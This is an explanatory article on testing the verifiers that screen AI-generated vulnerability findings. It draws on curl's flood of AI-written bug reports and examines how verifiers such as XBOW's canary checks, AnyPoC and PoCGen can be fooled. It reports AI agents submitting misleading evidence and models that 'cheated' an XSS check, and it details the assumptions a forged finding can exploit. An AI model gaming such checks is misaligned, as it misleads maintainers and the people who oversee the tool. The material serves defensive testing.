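# Bypass testing of AI-assisted security tools: trying to get false findings past the verifier

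## AI-made security findings and why they need checking

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner meant to forbid, such as reading other people's data or running commands on a server. Language models now search for such flaws, but they produce claims much faster than people can check them, and many of the claims are wrong. Developers of AI security tools therefore add a verifier, which accepts or rejects each claim before it reaches the recipient. In bypass testing, a tester deliberately feeds the verifier claims known to be false and counts how many get through.

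### A file on a server

Suppose a web application lets visitors download product manuals by file name. An AI tool examines the application and reports that a visitor can read any file on the server by changing the file name in the request. That report is a *finding*, a claim that a named piece of software has a security vulnerability, together with the evidence offered for it. The part of the tool that proposes findings is the *finder*, usually a language model that can also run commands and send web requests. Its evidence here is a *proof of concept* (PoC), a program or request meant to trigger the vulnerability and show that it is real. The PoC requests `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists user accounts on a Unix-like system, and the finder attaches the response.

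In his Black Hat talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher at XBOW, which builds AI agents for attacking software, described an agent that produced a worthless list of accounts that looked like proof. The agent had made a quoting mistake in a command and was reading the password file on its own machine. Dolan-Gavitt used the case to argue against the common hope that models would stop raising false alarms once they could run commands and test their claims.

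The agent's report was a *false finding*, meaning a finding whose claim is untrue or whose evidence does not come from the vulnerability it names. The server might still have had the flaw, but the agent's evidence had no bearing on whether it did. The *verifier* should catch such reports. It accepts or rejects findings before a person or another system acts on them, and it can be ordinary code, a second model or a mixture. For the manuals application, it might send the request itself from a separate machine and inspect the reply. A *bypass* occurs when the verifier accepts a false finding.

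### What unchecked findings cost

The best public record of what happens without a good verifier comes from curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data that runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. From 2019 curl had a bug bounty, which paid outside researchers to report vulnerabilities privately. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on the reports for years. In *curl bug-bounty stats*, Stenberg (2024) counted 477 reports up to October 2024. The team confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities, or 15.4%. Another 92 described bugs with no effect on security, and 311 described no bug at all.

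Most reports were already wrong before AI-made reports became common, and the proportion then grew. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 5% of that year's submissions were genuine and about a fifth were "AI slop", the usual name for careless machine-made text. He told the trade press that the genuine share for 2025 ended up below 5%. Early in 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability. He closed the bounty that January, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026).

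The false reports had also become harder to dismiss. Stenberg told Computer Weekly that bad reports used to be easy to spot, but the new ones were long, detailed and plausible, and their inconsistencies could take some time to show. In *Agents vs. agents* (2026), the security team at Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine, estimates that a typical report takes a senior engineer 30 to 60 minutes. The team counted over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in the previous two years combined. Going through them all by hand would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours.

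Even Google, which has far more staff than curl, has limited the reports it accepts. On 1 October 2026 it stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its reward programme for open-source software, which covers projects such as the Go programming language, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). The programme had paid between $100 and $31,337 a report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (2026). Google blamed a rise in automated submissions and described the vast majority as invalid, without giving a number. It still accepts reports about the programme's supply chain, meaning the route by which code reaches users. In a post quoted at length in TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (2026), Google promised an update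 in the first quarter of 2027 but gave no date for reopening.

Curl is an outlier, and its reports have since improved. HackerOne, the platform that hosted its bounty, compared it with other open-source programmes and found that those of Ruby, Node and Rails had seen no meaningful growth in reports over the same year. In *The pressure*, in the spring of 2026, Stenberg described curl receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, with quality "way higher than ever before". According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, the share that the team confirmed also passed its 2024 level. Curl had stopped paying for reports within weeks of stronger models arriving, and its figures cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

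Reports still needed checking after their quality improved. In one April week, curl received seven and confirmed one, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. The typical error had shifted from invented bugs to real bugs wrongly reported as vulnerabilities. An outside tester ran Mythos, an Anthropic model then open only to selected organisations, over curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent Stenberg a report listing five "confirmed" security vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek reported that a review found three were known issues described in curl's documentation and a fourth was an ordinary bug, leaving one vulnerability.

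### When software closes the report

Bug-bounty platforms have responded to the volume of reports by using AI of their own for triage, the first sorting of incoming reports. Over 2026, they went from using it to help people sort reports to having it sort some by itself.

In May, HackerOne's head of operations, Tony Lee, presented agents for spotting duplicates, flagging urgent cases and assisting with reports as a way to free staff for decisions that only humans can make. In the November update to the same article, *Navigating the AI Wave*, Lee (2026) reported that agents now close clear-cut reports automatically: spam, duplicates, and reports that are merely informative or do not apply. Agents process close to 50% of report volume. According to Lee, HackerOne phased in the closures between July and September, and only after the agents had shown higher accuracy than its baseline. A report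 goes back to a person if the researcher comments on the closure, and the customer can reopen it.

HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, said in October that AI was triaging 70% of its submissions fully autonomously and that the company wanted to reach 85% by the end of the year (Ng, 2026, *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*). By contrast, Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, says in an undated statement that a member of its triage team reviews every automated submission by hand.

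Elastic falls between them. Its engineers write that they are not comfortable with AI closing bounty reports on its own, and a human makes the final decision. But HackerOne's AI screens the reports first, and only those it marks for validation enter Elastic's pipeline. A true report that the AI screens out never reaches Elastic's more careful review.

These are the companies' accounts of their own products. In these statements, neither HackerOne nor HackenProof says how many genuine vulnerabilities its AI closed by mistake or how many false findings it let through. HackerOne's safeguard also depends on the researcher noticing the closure and objecting.

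In November 2026, OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans open-source projects which sign up for it, sent the curl team an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. Each came with a written report and a reproducer, a small program that triggers the fault. Stenberg recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as "just bugs" and decided three were not even that. The the fix proposed for the last one would have introduced the vulnerability it warned of. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but used the word vulnerability far too readily. He added that curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity issues, which accounts for part of the gap between reported and confirmed vulnerabilities. The maintainers spent several days sorting the reports.

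### Why a good verifier can still be mostly wrong

A verifier that is right 99 times in 100 may not be good enough if real vulnerabilities are rare among the claims it receives. Dolan-Gavitt used a standard example from medicine to explain why. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of people who have it and 99% of people who do not. Someone who tests positive then has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

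If a million people take the test and 100 of them have the disease, 99 of those 100 test positive. The test also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999. Of the 10,098 positive results, only 99 are right, or just under 1%. This happens even though the test is working properly, because there are so many more healthy people than sick ones that a small error rate among the healthy produces far more false positives than true ones.

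The same arithmetic applies to findings. Suppose a finder proposes 10,000 candidate findings, of which 100 are real. The verifier's *true-finding acceptance rate*, the share of real findings it accepts, is 90%, so 90 real findings get through. If it also accepts 1% of the 9,900 false ones, 99 false findings get through too, and slightly more than half of the accepted findings are false. If it accepts only 0.1% of the false ones, about 10 get through with the 90 real ones.

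In general, let *r* be the share of candidates that are real, *t* the true-finding acceptance rate and *f* the share of false findings that the verifier accepts. The share of accepted findings that are true is then

*rt* / (*rt* + (1 − *r*)*f*).

The table shows this calculation for 10,000 candidates with *t* at 90%. Its last two rows use round figures close to curl's confirmation rates in 2025 and earlier years.

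| Candidates that are real | False findings accepted | True findings passed on | False findings passed on | Accepted findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| 5% | 1% | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| 15% | 1% | 1,350 | 85 | 94% |

A verifier with the same error rates looks excellent on the old curl inbox and poor on the output of a finder that guesses freely. A vendor's figure for how many accepted findings proved true is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what findings the verifier was given. In the first row, reducing *f* helps far more than raising *t*. Raising *t* from 90% to 100% would give 100 true findings and 99 false ones, so 50% of accepted findings would be true instead of 48%. Cutting *f* to a tenth of its value would raise that share to 90%.

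Unlike the disease in the medical example, security findings can be tailored to the test. Crediting a finder for every accepted finding encourages it to produce whatever the verifier wrongly accepts, and bounties give people the same incentive. An *f* measured on last year's honest mistakes may therefore be far too low for this year's submissions.

### Two ways to be wrong

A verifier can accept a false finding or reject a true one, and reducing the first error tends to increase the second. Dolan-Gavitt illustrated this trade-off with file reading. A lenient verifier requires one web request that returns the server's `/etc/passwd`, so more false findings pass because a single reply that looks right is enough. A strict verifier requires a script that takes any file name and returns that file from the server. A false finding is much less likely to pass this test by accident, but the test also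 rejects real flaws that expose only some files or that the finder cannot turn into a working script.

Rejecting a true finding can do serious harm. In the autumn of 2026, one report to curl described what Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, called a "rather significant flaw", and the project moved its next release a few weeks earlier because of it. If a verifier had rejected that report as false, the flaw would have stayed in the software until someone else found it, possibly someone who did not intend to report it.

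A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a verifier's errors are accepting false findings or rejecting true ones. In the example with 10,000 candidates, the verifier that accepts 90% of true findings and 1% of false ones judges 9,891 candidates correctly, or 98.9%. A useless verifier that rejects everything scores 99%. Elastic's headline figure, that its triage agent agreed with human decisions on 85% of 764 old reports, has the same limitation. On a sample of 300 reports, five rounds of tuning raised the agent's precision, the share of its acceptances that humans had also accepted, from 52% to 68%, so about a third of its acceptances were still wrong by the human standard. When Elastic then ran the agent on its full archive of over 3,300 reports, it accepted reports of injection flaws, in which an attacker's input runs as commands, too readily and rejected reports of cross-site scripting,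 in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, too readily.

In bypass testing, the tester builds false findings, each designed to exploit an assumption in the verifier, and measures the share that the verifier accepts. The tester also includes true findings as controls, because otherwise a verifier that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

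## What counts as a false finding and what counts as a bypass

A tester who feeds false findings to a verifier has to know what is false about each one, because that determines what the verifier needs to catch it. A text search is enough to catch a report about a function that doesn't exist. If a report flags server behavior that the owner intended, the verifier needs some knowledge of what the owner wants.

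### Five kinds of false finding

Some findings cite code that does not exist. In May 2025 curl received a report titled *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit*. The reporter named a function, `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, as evidence of memory corruption, and also supplied a rule for detecting the attack on a network and advice on hardening curl. Stenberg replied that there was no such function. Its name begins like those in ngtcp2, a real library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so it looked plausible until someone searched for it. The search has to cover the right versions of both the program and its libraries, or the verifier will reject true findings too.

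Other false findings report a nonexistent flaw in real code. On 28 December 2023, someone reported a buffer overflow in curl's WebSocket code, meaning that the code could write past the end of the memory it had reserved. The report was in good English and included a proposed fix. Stenberg recalls in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that within 19 minutes he had read the code three times, found no overflow and asked where it was. He closed the report that afternoon, after the reporter had given several invented answers.

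*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such errors, offers one explanation. Words such as `malloc` and `memcpy`, which reserve and copy memory in C programs, lead models to describe familiar vulnerabilities even when the surrounding code is safe. *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which Stenberg posted on GitHub as bagder, lists 36 reports up to November 2025. Five of their titles name `strcpy`, a function that copies text without checking whether it fits. A call to `strcpy` is harmless if the program has already checked the length.

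Real bugs with no effect on security also count as false findings, because the finder claimed a vulnerability and there isn't one. At curl they now matter more than made-up reports, which Stenberg wrote in the autumn of 2026 had practically disappeared since the spring. Findings he calls "just a bug" made up about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year, and 80% of the 45 findings from OSS Scanner. A test suite that contains only reports about imaginary functions would therefore test a verifier against mistakes typical of 2025 and leave out these bugs.

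Sometimes the effect is real but has another cause. The agent that read its own machine's password file did obtain a real password file, but not the target's. Dolan-Gavitt found a subtler case when he ran agents against web applications containing *canaries*, which are secret, hard-to-guess strings that he had planted where only a successful attacker could read them. He advised changing the applications' default passwords first, because otherwise many apparent successes came from agents logging in as the administrator. Those agents read the right secret on the right machine, but they got it through a password that the tester had left unchanged, and the application's code might have been sound.

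A finding can also assume access that already amounts to a breach. In *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a software maintainer who writes as defnull gives four examples from real reports:

- A web application serves files from a public folder. If the folder contains a link to `/etc/passwd`, a visitor can read the server's list of user accounts.
- A web framework lets developers add headers to a response. An attacker can abuse this if the developer passes untrusted input straight into a header and the server software also ignores the HTTP standard.
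- A server reads signed cookies with Python's pickle format, which can run code as it loads. An attacker who has the secret signing key can run commands.
- An internal function fails on badly encoded text. The PoC calls the function directly and so skips the safeguards that normally surround it.

A tester can judge such a finding by asking what the reported flaw adds to the access it assumes. Someone who can place a link in the server's public folder can already write to the server, and someone who can call an internal function directly is already running code inside the program. The cookie example is less clear. A stolen signing key lets an attacker forge cookies, but pickle makes it possible to go further and run commands on the server, which is usually much worse. Defnull makes an exception for bugs that drastically raise the impact of another common bug, and thinks they deserve a fix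 but usually not a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

Finally, the behaviour may be intended. One report on Stenberg's list claims that curl discloses local files through `file://` addresses. These addresses point to files on the user's own computer, which curl is supposed to read. The Mythos report similarly listed three documented shortcomings as vulnerabilities. Documentation written before a report is good evidence of intent, although an owner could document a real vulnerability without fixing it.

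### When an acceptance is a bypass

A finding is false if its claim is false or its evidence does not come from the vulnerability that the claim names. A bypass occurs when the verifier accepts a false finding, meaning that it passes the finding on as established to whoever acts next. If the verifier returns "unsure" and refers the finding to a person to decide, it has not accepted the finding, and the tester should count that outcome separately.

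Whether something counts as a bypass doesn't depend on the finder's intentions or the verifier's reasoning. A quoting mistake can cause a bypass as easily as a deliberate forgery can. A verifier that rejects a false finding for a bad reason has still avoided a bypass.

The claim has to be specific enough to be true or false. "This code has a flaw" may be true of one version but not the next, or true on an open network but not behind a firewall. For each case, the tester should record the software version, its configuration and the attacker's initial access.

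The tester must also supply the *ground truth*, the correct label for each case, without using the verifier under test. The finder's own confidence can't serve as ground truth. According to a note that Stenberg quotes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the same tool that found the candidates had also rechecked each one against the source code before recording it, yet his team kept only one of the five.

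Security experts can provide independent labels, as they did by hand for every case in *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents judge whether vulnerabilities in software components are exploitable. The agents ran in sealed containers with no access to the labels. A tester who writes the target program can also build a case that is false from the start, for instance by having the program check the length before every copy.

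No expert can tell from code alone what a project regards as a vulnerability. The maintainers decide that, and they can change their minds. Under curl's stricter bar for low severity, a report that the project would once have confirmed may now be just a bug. Anyone can object to a verdict, and the maintainers will reassess it if the argument is good. They also have a stake in the verdict, since every confirmed vulnerability brings them more work, and Stenberg says openly that he aims to turn down more reports. A tester can reasonably leave policy questions to the maintainers, using their written policy on a stated date, and have someone else check factual questions, such as whether memory overflows.

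### Hard cases

Many home storage applications let users read any file on the server by design. Dolan-Gavitt gives them as an example of a false positive that survives even a canary check. The agent finds the planted string and the verifier confirms that it is the right one, but this shows only that the agent read the file, not that the owner had forbidden it. If the verifier accepts this as a vulnerability, that is a bypass. The finding would be real if a stranger without an account could read the same files and the owner had meant to allow only logged-in users. The tester therefore has to write down who may read which files before the run starts.

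A true vulnerability with a fake PoC is also a bypass under the definition above. Suppose the manuals application really does let visitors read any file, but the finder attaches a password file from its own machine. A verifier that accepts this evidence would also have accepted it if the application had been secure, so the acceptance shouldn't count as a success. Rejecting the report might lose a real vulnerability, which is a reason to send the finding back for better evidence and to report these cases separately from those in which nothing is wrong with the software.

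The tester should settle one exception in advance. If the verifier ignores the attached PoC and reads the file by sending its own request, the finding it forwards has sound evidence, so no bypass has occurred.

Inflated severity also needs a rule. OSS Scanner rated one of its 45 curl findings as medium, and the maintainers lowered it to low. The vulnerability was real, so accepting the finding would not have been a bypass. But a severity rating often rests on a factual claim. In 2026 the curl maintainers fixed a flaw in the handling of HTTP/2 uploads that could in principle let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. They rated it high but not critical, because the attack needs so many conditions that a crash is the most likely result.

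A workable rule is to count the stated effect as part of the claim, but not the severity rating. If the finder claims that an attacker can run code but the flaw can only cause a crash, the claim is false, and it is a bypass if the verifier accepts it. If the finder describes the effect correctly but wrongly rates it critical, the tester records a rating error. The rule also needs a minimum severity, because below some level a project no longer considers the problem a vulnerability.

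Duplicates are not bypasses. If two people report the same open vulnerability with sound evidence, both findings are true. If the verifier is also supposed to remove duplicates, accepting one may be a failure, but the tester should measure such failures separately from bypasses.

An old vulnerability described in new wording can be a false finding. Ding and colleagues describe "silent" fixes, in which developers repair a vulnerability without announcing it. A language model trained on the code changes could present the repaired flaw as a new discovery, and the verifier would find no public record to contradict it. If the finder claims that the current version is vulnerable, the finding is false and accepting it is a bypass. Running the PoC against the current version might expose the error, but searching for earlier reports would not.

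### Accuracy benchmarks and evasion

An accuracy benchmark can resemble a bypass suite, since both contain safe code that looks dangerous. The largest recent example is the Deception Benchmark, which Amazon Web Services released in September 2026 and described in *The state of AI for security*. It has 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages, covering more than 70 types of weakness. A model sees each sample once, without tools or hints, and has to classify it as vulnerable or safe. In one typical trap, a web page puts a visitor's input into a database query. The code looks vulnerable to injection, but the query is written so that the database treats the input purely as data.

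AWS generated the samples, then repeatedly tested them on leading models and made them harder, discarding those that the models got right easily. In 6,988 of the 9,695 scored samples, a vulnerable and a safe version differ by a subtle fix. In the other 2,707, the code stays the same but its surroundings change. For example, a network rule may block the attack.

Several reviewers checked each label without seeing one another's answers or the original reasoning. Disagreements went to adjudication and, if that failed, to people. AWS moved samples with disputed labels to an unscored pool instead of correcting them, so that a wrong correction could not enter the results. People then checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no label errors, though a check of that size could easily miss an error rate of 1% or 2%.

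AWS tested 12 models with two prompts, a direct one and one it calls proof-of-exploit. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Safe code flagged, direct | Real flaws missed, direct | Safe code flagged, proof-of-exploit | Real flaws missed, proof-of-exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
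| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

With the direct prompt, most models labeled nearly everything vulnerable. The second prompt reduced false alarms for all 12 models but made them miss more real flaws. No model kept both error rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum requirement for production use. Claude Opus 5 with the second prompt had the best overall accuracy, at 79.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

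These rates would probably be lower on ordinary code, because AWS kept the samples that were difficult for models. AWS also did not test complete security tools, which can run code and check a result in several steps. It doubts that extra steps would help much with safe code, because nothing can confirm that a flaw is absent the way a working exploit confirms that one exists.

The benchmark measures whether a model misreads code. A bypass test also gives the verifier a claim that the code is vulnerable and evidence designed to get past its checks. It covers the whole verifier, including any part that is ordinary code. A model could do well on the AWS samples and still accept a forged server response. Testers also cannot simply turn the safe samples into false findings, because AWS keeps the labels secret to stop developers from training on the answers.

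*Evasion* is the opposite error. The attacker has code with a real flaw, possibly planted, and wants a detector to classify it as safe. Ding and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who changed variable names and other surface features without changing what the programs did, and found that the models' judgements shifted dramatically. Security engineers often say that such an attack "bypasses" the detector, but the result is a missed vulnerability, not the false alarm that someone believes after a verifier is bypassed.

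### The older meaning of bypass testing

Software testers were using the term "bypass testing" long before AI security tools existed. *Bypass testing of web applications* (Offutt, Wu and colleagues, 2004) applied it to forms on web pages. A page may limit a name to 20 characters, offer three delivery options in a menu and use a script to check that a date is valid. These checks run in the visitor's browser, where the visitor can change or remove them and send anything to the server. Offutt and colleagues proposed bypassing the checks on purpose to find out whether the server would detect invalid input.

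The University of Virginia still teaches the method. In her course slides, *Bypass Testing of Web Applications*, Praphamontripong (2025) has students list every restriction that a page imposes and then break them by rule, sending text that is too long, choosing a value that the menu does not offer or altering a hidden field. A server passes if it rejects the input with a message or safely ignores it. It fails if it stores the invalid data, grants access it should refuse or shows the visitor an internal error. In *A case study on bypass testing of web applications*, Offutt, Papadimitriou and Praphamontripong (2014) tried the method on 16 widely used commercial applications and found failures in 14.

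The older tests go around a check, while a false finding goes through the check and is wrongly accepted. Both exploit misplaced trust in something the other side controls. A web server is exposed if it relies on checks run in the visitor's browser, and a verifier is exposed in the same way if it relies on a log or server response supplied by the finder. In both cases, the tester lists the receiving side's assumptions and builds an input to violate each one.

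## Kinds of verifier and what each takes on trust

A verifier can check only part of a finding, such as whether a string matches or a program crashes, and takes the rest on trust. An *attack class* is a group of test cases that exploit the same assumption. A tester who knows how a verifier works can therefore decide which classes to include. Some verifiers run ordinary code on a piece of evidence, some rerun the proof of concept (PoC), and some have a language model argue against the claim. Many products combine these methods.

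### Code that tests the evidence

XBOW requires its agents to supply evidence that ordinary code can check. Dolan-Gavitt said that asking a model whether a vulnerability was real produced very high false-positive rates, though he acknowledged that this might change. He sorted XBOW's checks by how much help they need from the target's owner. Canaries need the most, because someone has to plant them.

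XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens* describes the procedure for customers. For the manuals application, the owner would generate a long random string, write it to a file such as `/flag.txt` and keep the file outside the folder that the web server publishes. The owner would then enter the file's location and the string in XBOW's settings. When the test starts, XBOW passes on only the location and a SHA-256 hash of the string, a fixed-length fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the string. XBOW checks whatever the agents find against that hash.

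A canary in a database table tests for SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. A canary on an internal web server tests for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to machines that outsiders cannot reach. XBOW's agents found a flaw of this kind in Apache Druid, a database system. Druid built a web address by joining strings, and an @ sign in the agent's request redirected Druid's own request to the internal server with the canary. Owners can also plant canaries by hand in private profile fields or administrator pages, which is how Dolan-Gavitt's team found a flaw in the access rules of Redmine, a project management system.

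A matching string is strong evidence that the agent obtained the secret, but it does not show how. The check relies on the secret being nowhere else, and XBOW's instructions suggest that this can easily fail. Customers have to keep the canary out of public fields, logs, error messages and any source code they upload, and XBOW advises replacing it after each assessment. The secret must also be hard to guess. XBOW's example for a custom location is the email address `admin-2@example.com`, which an agent might guess after seeing another administrator's address. Hashing the canary would not prevent this, because a correct guess produces the correct hash.

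The verifier also takes it on trust that the agent used the vulnerability it reported. Dolan-Gavitt advised exposing only the network ports that an application needs, because models are good at exploiting services such as FastCGI, which passes requests from a web server to a program. If an agent read the canary through an exposed FastCGI port but reported a flaw in the download page, the canary would match and the verifier would accept the finding even if the page had no such flaw.

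Other checks, such as the one for *cross-site scripting* (XSS), need no help from the owner. Suppose the manuals application repeats a visitor's search words on the results page without making them harmless. An attacker could send someone a link with a script in the search words. When that person opened the link, the script could act on the site in their name.

To check for XSS, XBOW asks the agent for a link and, if necessary, browser state such as a logged-in session. A headless browser, which a program controls without a visible window, opens the link. The verifier then checks that a pop-up with an agreed message appeared on the target's host.

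The pop-up shows that a script ran in the test browser. The verifier assumes that a flaw in the target let the script in and that a victim's browser would behave the same way. These assumptions can fail if the test browser has weaker security settings than a normal one. They can also fail if the supplied browser state already contains the script, for example in a cookie that an attacker could not have set in anyone else's browser. Dolan-Gavitt described three cases in which a model cheated this check.

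XBOW can test for SQL injection without a canary by comparing response times. The agent supplies two web requests, one meant to make the database wait one second and the other five. XBOW's code sends both itself and measures the difference in response time, which should be about four seconds. The agent can adapt the requests to the target, for instance by encoding them as the application expects.

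The verifier measures only how long the whole response takes, and infers from this what the database did. If searching the manuals takes longer over a wider date range, a narrow search and a wide one could produce the same four-second gap without any injection. Network delays could also produce it by chance. The verifier would have better evidence if it chose new delays itself, repeated the requests in random order and required them to differ only in the length of the delay.

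XBOW's check for cache poisoning compares responses with normal behaviour. A web cache keeps copies of pages for later visitors, and an attacker can poison it by making it store an error page. The code sends the normal request ten times and discards responses that vary on their own. It then sends an altered request that should cause an error, and tests whether a later normal request also gets the error.

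Dolan-Gavitt's lenient check for file reads, a single request for `/etc/passwd`, assumes that text resembling a password file is the target's real one. Password files on different machines look much alike, so a decoy or a copy could pass. The strict check uses a script, which lets the verifier choose a file after the agent has finished and so rules out a prepared answer. The verifier then has to run the agent's code, and relies on that code to fetch the file from the target rather than from the machine running it. The verifier could request a file that exists only on the target, but someone would have to plant it first, as with a canary.

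Even XBOW confirms only a minority of vulnerability types with ordinary code. Its *Vulnerability classification* lists 15 such types, including XSS and SQL injection, and 39 that AI agents confirm, including business-logic errors and race conditions, which depend on the timing of events. XBOW acknowledges that the agents may let some false positives through but says there are none among the 15 types confirmed by code. That claim is too strong, because a canary check would wrongly confirm a vulnerability in Dolan-Gavitt's home storage applications, which let users read files by design.

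### Rerunning the proof of concept

Many flaws don't produce a fixed string or a pop-up. A browser bug may need a script to trigger it, and a compiler bug may need a specially written source file. *ANYPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes any written bug report and either produces a working PoC or rejects the report.

AnyPoC divides the work among several agents. An analyser checks the report's facts against the source code and discards the report if they are wrong. A generator then writes a PoC, runs it and saves the logs. Finally, a checker receives the report, the PoC and the logs, but not the generator's reasoning.

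The checker works out what signal a real bug should produce, such as an error from a tool that detects memory misuse. It then copies the PoC into a fresh workspace, runs it and looks for that signal. Zhao and colleagues instruct the checker to give its own results priority over the generator's logs and to judge whether a real user or attacker could create the conditions that the PoC needs.

According to one report, a program cut a 64-bit number to 32 bits and could overflow as a result. The checker ran the PoC in several settings and rejected it because a tool that detects undefined behaviour (operations whose result the programming language does not define) never produced the expected error.

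Rerunning the PoC protects against invented logs, but the generator still influences the outcome because it wrote the PoC, and the checker reads the PoC and its logs before deciding what signal to expect. If the PoC prints its own convincing crash message, the checker has to detect that the message did not come from the target. The target also has to be a clean copy, because a fresh workspace helps little if the generator has altered the installed program.

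Zhao and colleagues tested AnyPoC on 96 true and 96 false bug reports about seven large systems, including Chromium and OpenSSL. They compared it with two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, using the same models.

| System | False reports rejected | True reports given a valid PoC | True reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 4 of 96 | 43 of 96 | 2 of 96 |
| AnyPoC with Claude | 82 of 96 | 62 of 96 | 28 of 96 |
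| Codex | 14 of 96 | 47 of 96 | 9 of 96 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 92 of 96 | 61 of 96 | 33 of 96 |

The last two columns leave out true reports that received invalid PoCs. AnyPoC was much better at rejecting false reports, though it also rejected about a third of the true ones. Half the false reports came from a set that AnyPoC had already rejected once, which favours it. Of the other 48, which came from the projects' own bug trackers, it rejected 40 with Claude and 47 with Codex.

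The rerun accounted for little of this success. Averaged over the two versions, the analyser rejected 62.5 false reports, the generator 18 and the checker 6.5. About 15.5 of the 96 false reports therefore reached the checker, which let 9 through. The reports that reached the checker were probably the hardest cases, but AnyPoC's overall result depends mainly on a model's reading of the source code.

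AnyPoC also handles all kinds of bugs, so a successful rerun does not show that a bug matters for security. Of the 121 new bugs it helped find, two had received CVE numbers. A finding that presents an ordinary bug as a vulnerability could pass because the bug does occur.

PoCGen takes a more rigid approach, with a fixed event that counts as success for each type of vulnerability. Simsek, Eghbali and Pradel (2026), in *PoCGen*, built it to write PoCs for known vulnerabilities in npm packages, which are reusable pieces of JavaScript code. It looks for these events:

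- For path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder, the program accesses a file called `flag.txt` above the current folder.
- For command injection, it runs `/usr/bin/genpoc`, a command that writes a file for the verifier to find.
- For code injection, it calls the built-in function `process.seteuid` with the number 42.
- For prototype pollution, in which an attacker changes the object from which other JavaScript objects inherit, a property called `exploited` appears on that object.
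- For regular-expression denial of service, in which a crafted text makes a pattern search extremely slow, a single text or pattern function runs for more than 1.5 seconds.

Simsek and colleagues call the event check necessary but not sufficient. PoCGen rejects any PoC that does not cause the event, but a PoC can cause the event without using the vulnerability. For example, a model could write its own slow search pattern and run it, which would take more than 1.5 seconds even if the package had no flaw.

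PoCGen therefore adds more checks. For code injection and prototype pollution, it searches the PoC's text for a line that causes the event directly. It then examines the call stack, the list of functions that were running when the event occurred, and rejects the PoC if the vulnerable function is not on it. Finally, it asks a model whether the PoC triggers the vulnerability described in the report.

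A function can be on the call stack without having caused the event. Many JavaScript functions accept another function as input and call it. A PoC could define a slow search function and pass it to the package, and the package's function would then be on the stack while the search ran. Only the model's final check could catch this.

One of the paper's examples seems to have passed every check without exploiting the flaw it targets. The flaw is a real path traversal vulnerability in tar-fs, a package that unpacks archives. The PoC has tar-fs unpack an archive containing `/flag.txt` into `/`, the top folder of the system. The file ends up above the current folder, as the event requires, and tar-fs is the package that writes it. But the PoC sets `/` as the destination, so the file never leaves the permitted folder. A repaired version of tar-fs should write the same file.

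A vulnerability can also be real without producing the event that PoCGen checks for. The package gitblame splits a file name at its slashes, then passes it to a system command without sanitizing it. An attacker can inject `& touch gitblame`, which contains no slash. PoCGen accepts only `/usr/bin/genpoc`, which the splitting breaks up, so no PoC for this vulnerability could pass.

PoCGen produced valid proofs of concept (PoCs) for 395 of 560 known vulnerabilities. All 560 were real, so the experiment could not measure how often PoCGen would accept a PoC for a vulnerability that did not exist.

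### A model that tries to disprove the claim

A rerun can show that an attack works under certain conditions, but someone still has to judge whether an attacker could create those conditions. Korda and Evron (2026), in *OpenAnt*, assign this judgment to a language model that plays the attacker. It may use a browser, but it has no access to the server, no administrator's password and no way to change the server's files. It must try several approaches before concluding that the code is safe, and record each step and whatever blocks it. An attack counts only if it harms someone other than the attacker.

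These limits address findings that assume access an attacker wouldn't have, such as the ability to place a link in a server's public folder. In tests on eight open-source projects, OpenAnt flagged 376 pieces of code as potentially vulnerable, and 190 remained after the simulated attack. This stage accepts a finding if the model judges that each step of the attack would work. The model could overlook a length check in another file and still describe a convincing attack.

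The limits may also be a poor fit for some software, such as OpenSSL, a library for encrypted communication. An attacker might target it by running a malicious server rather than by typing into a browser. The simulation reduced OpenSSL's flagged items from 28 to 3, but that drop alone does not show whether the 25 removed items were false.

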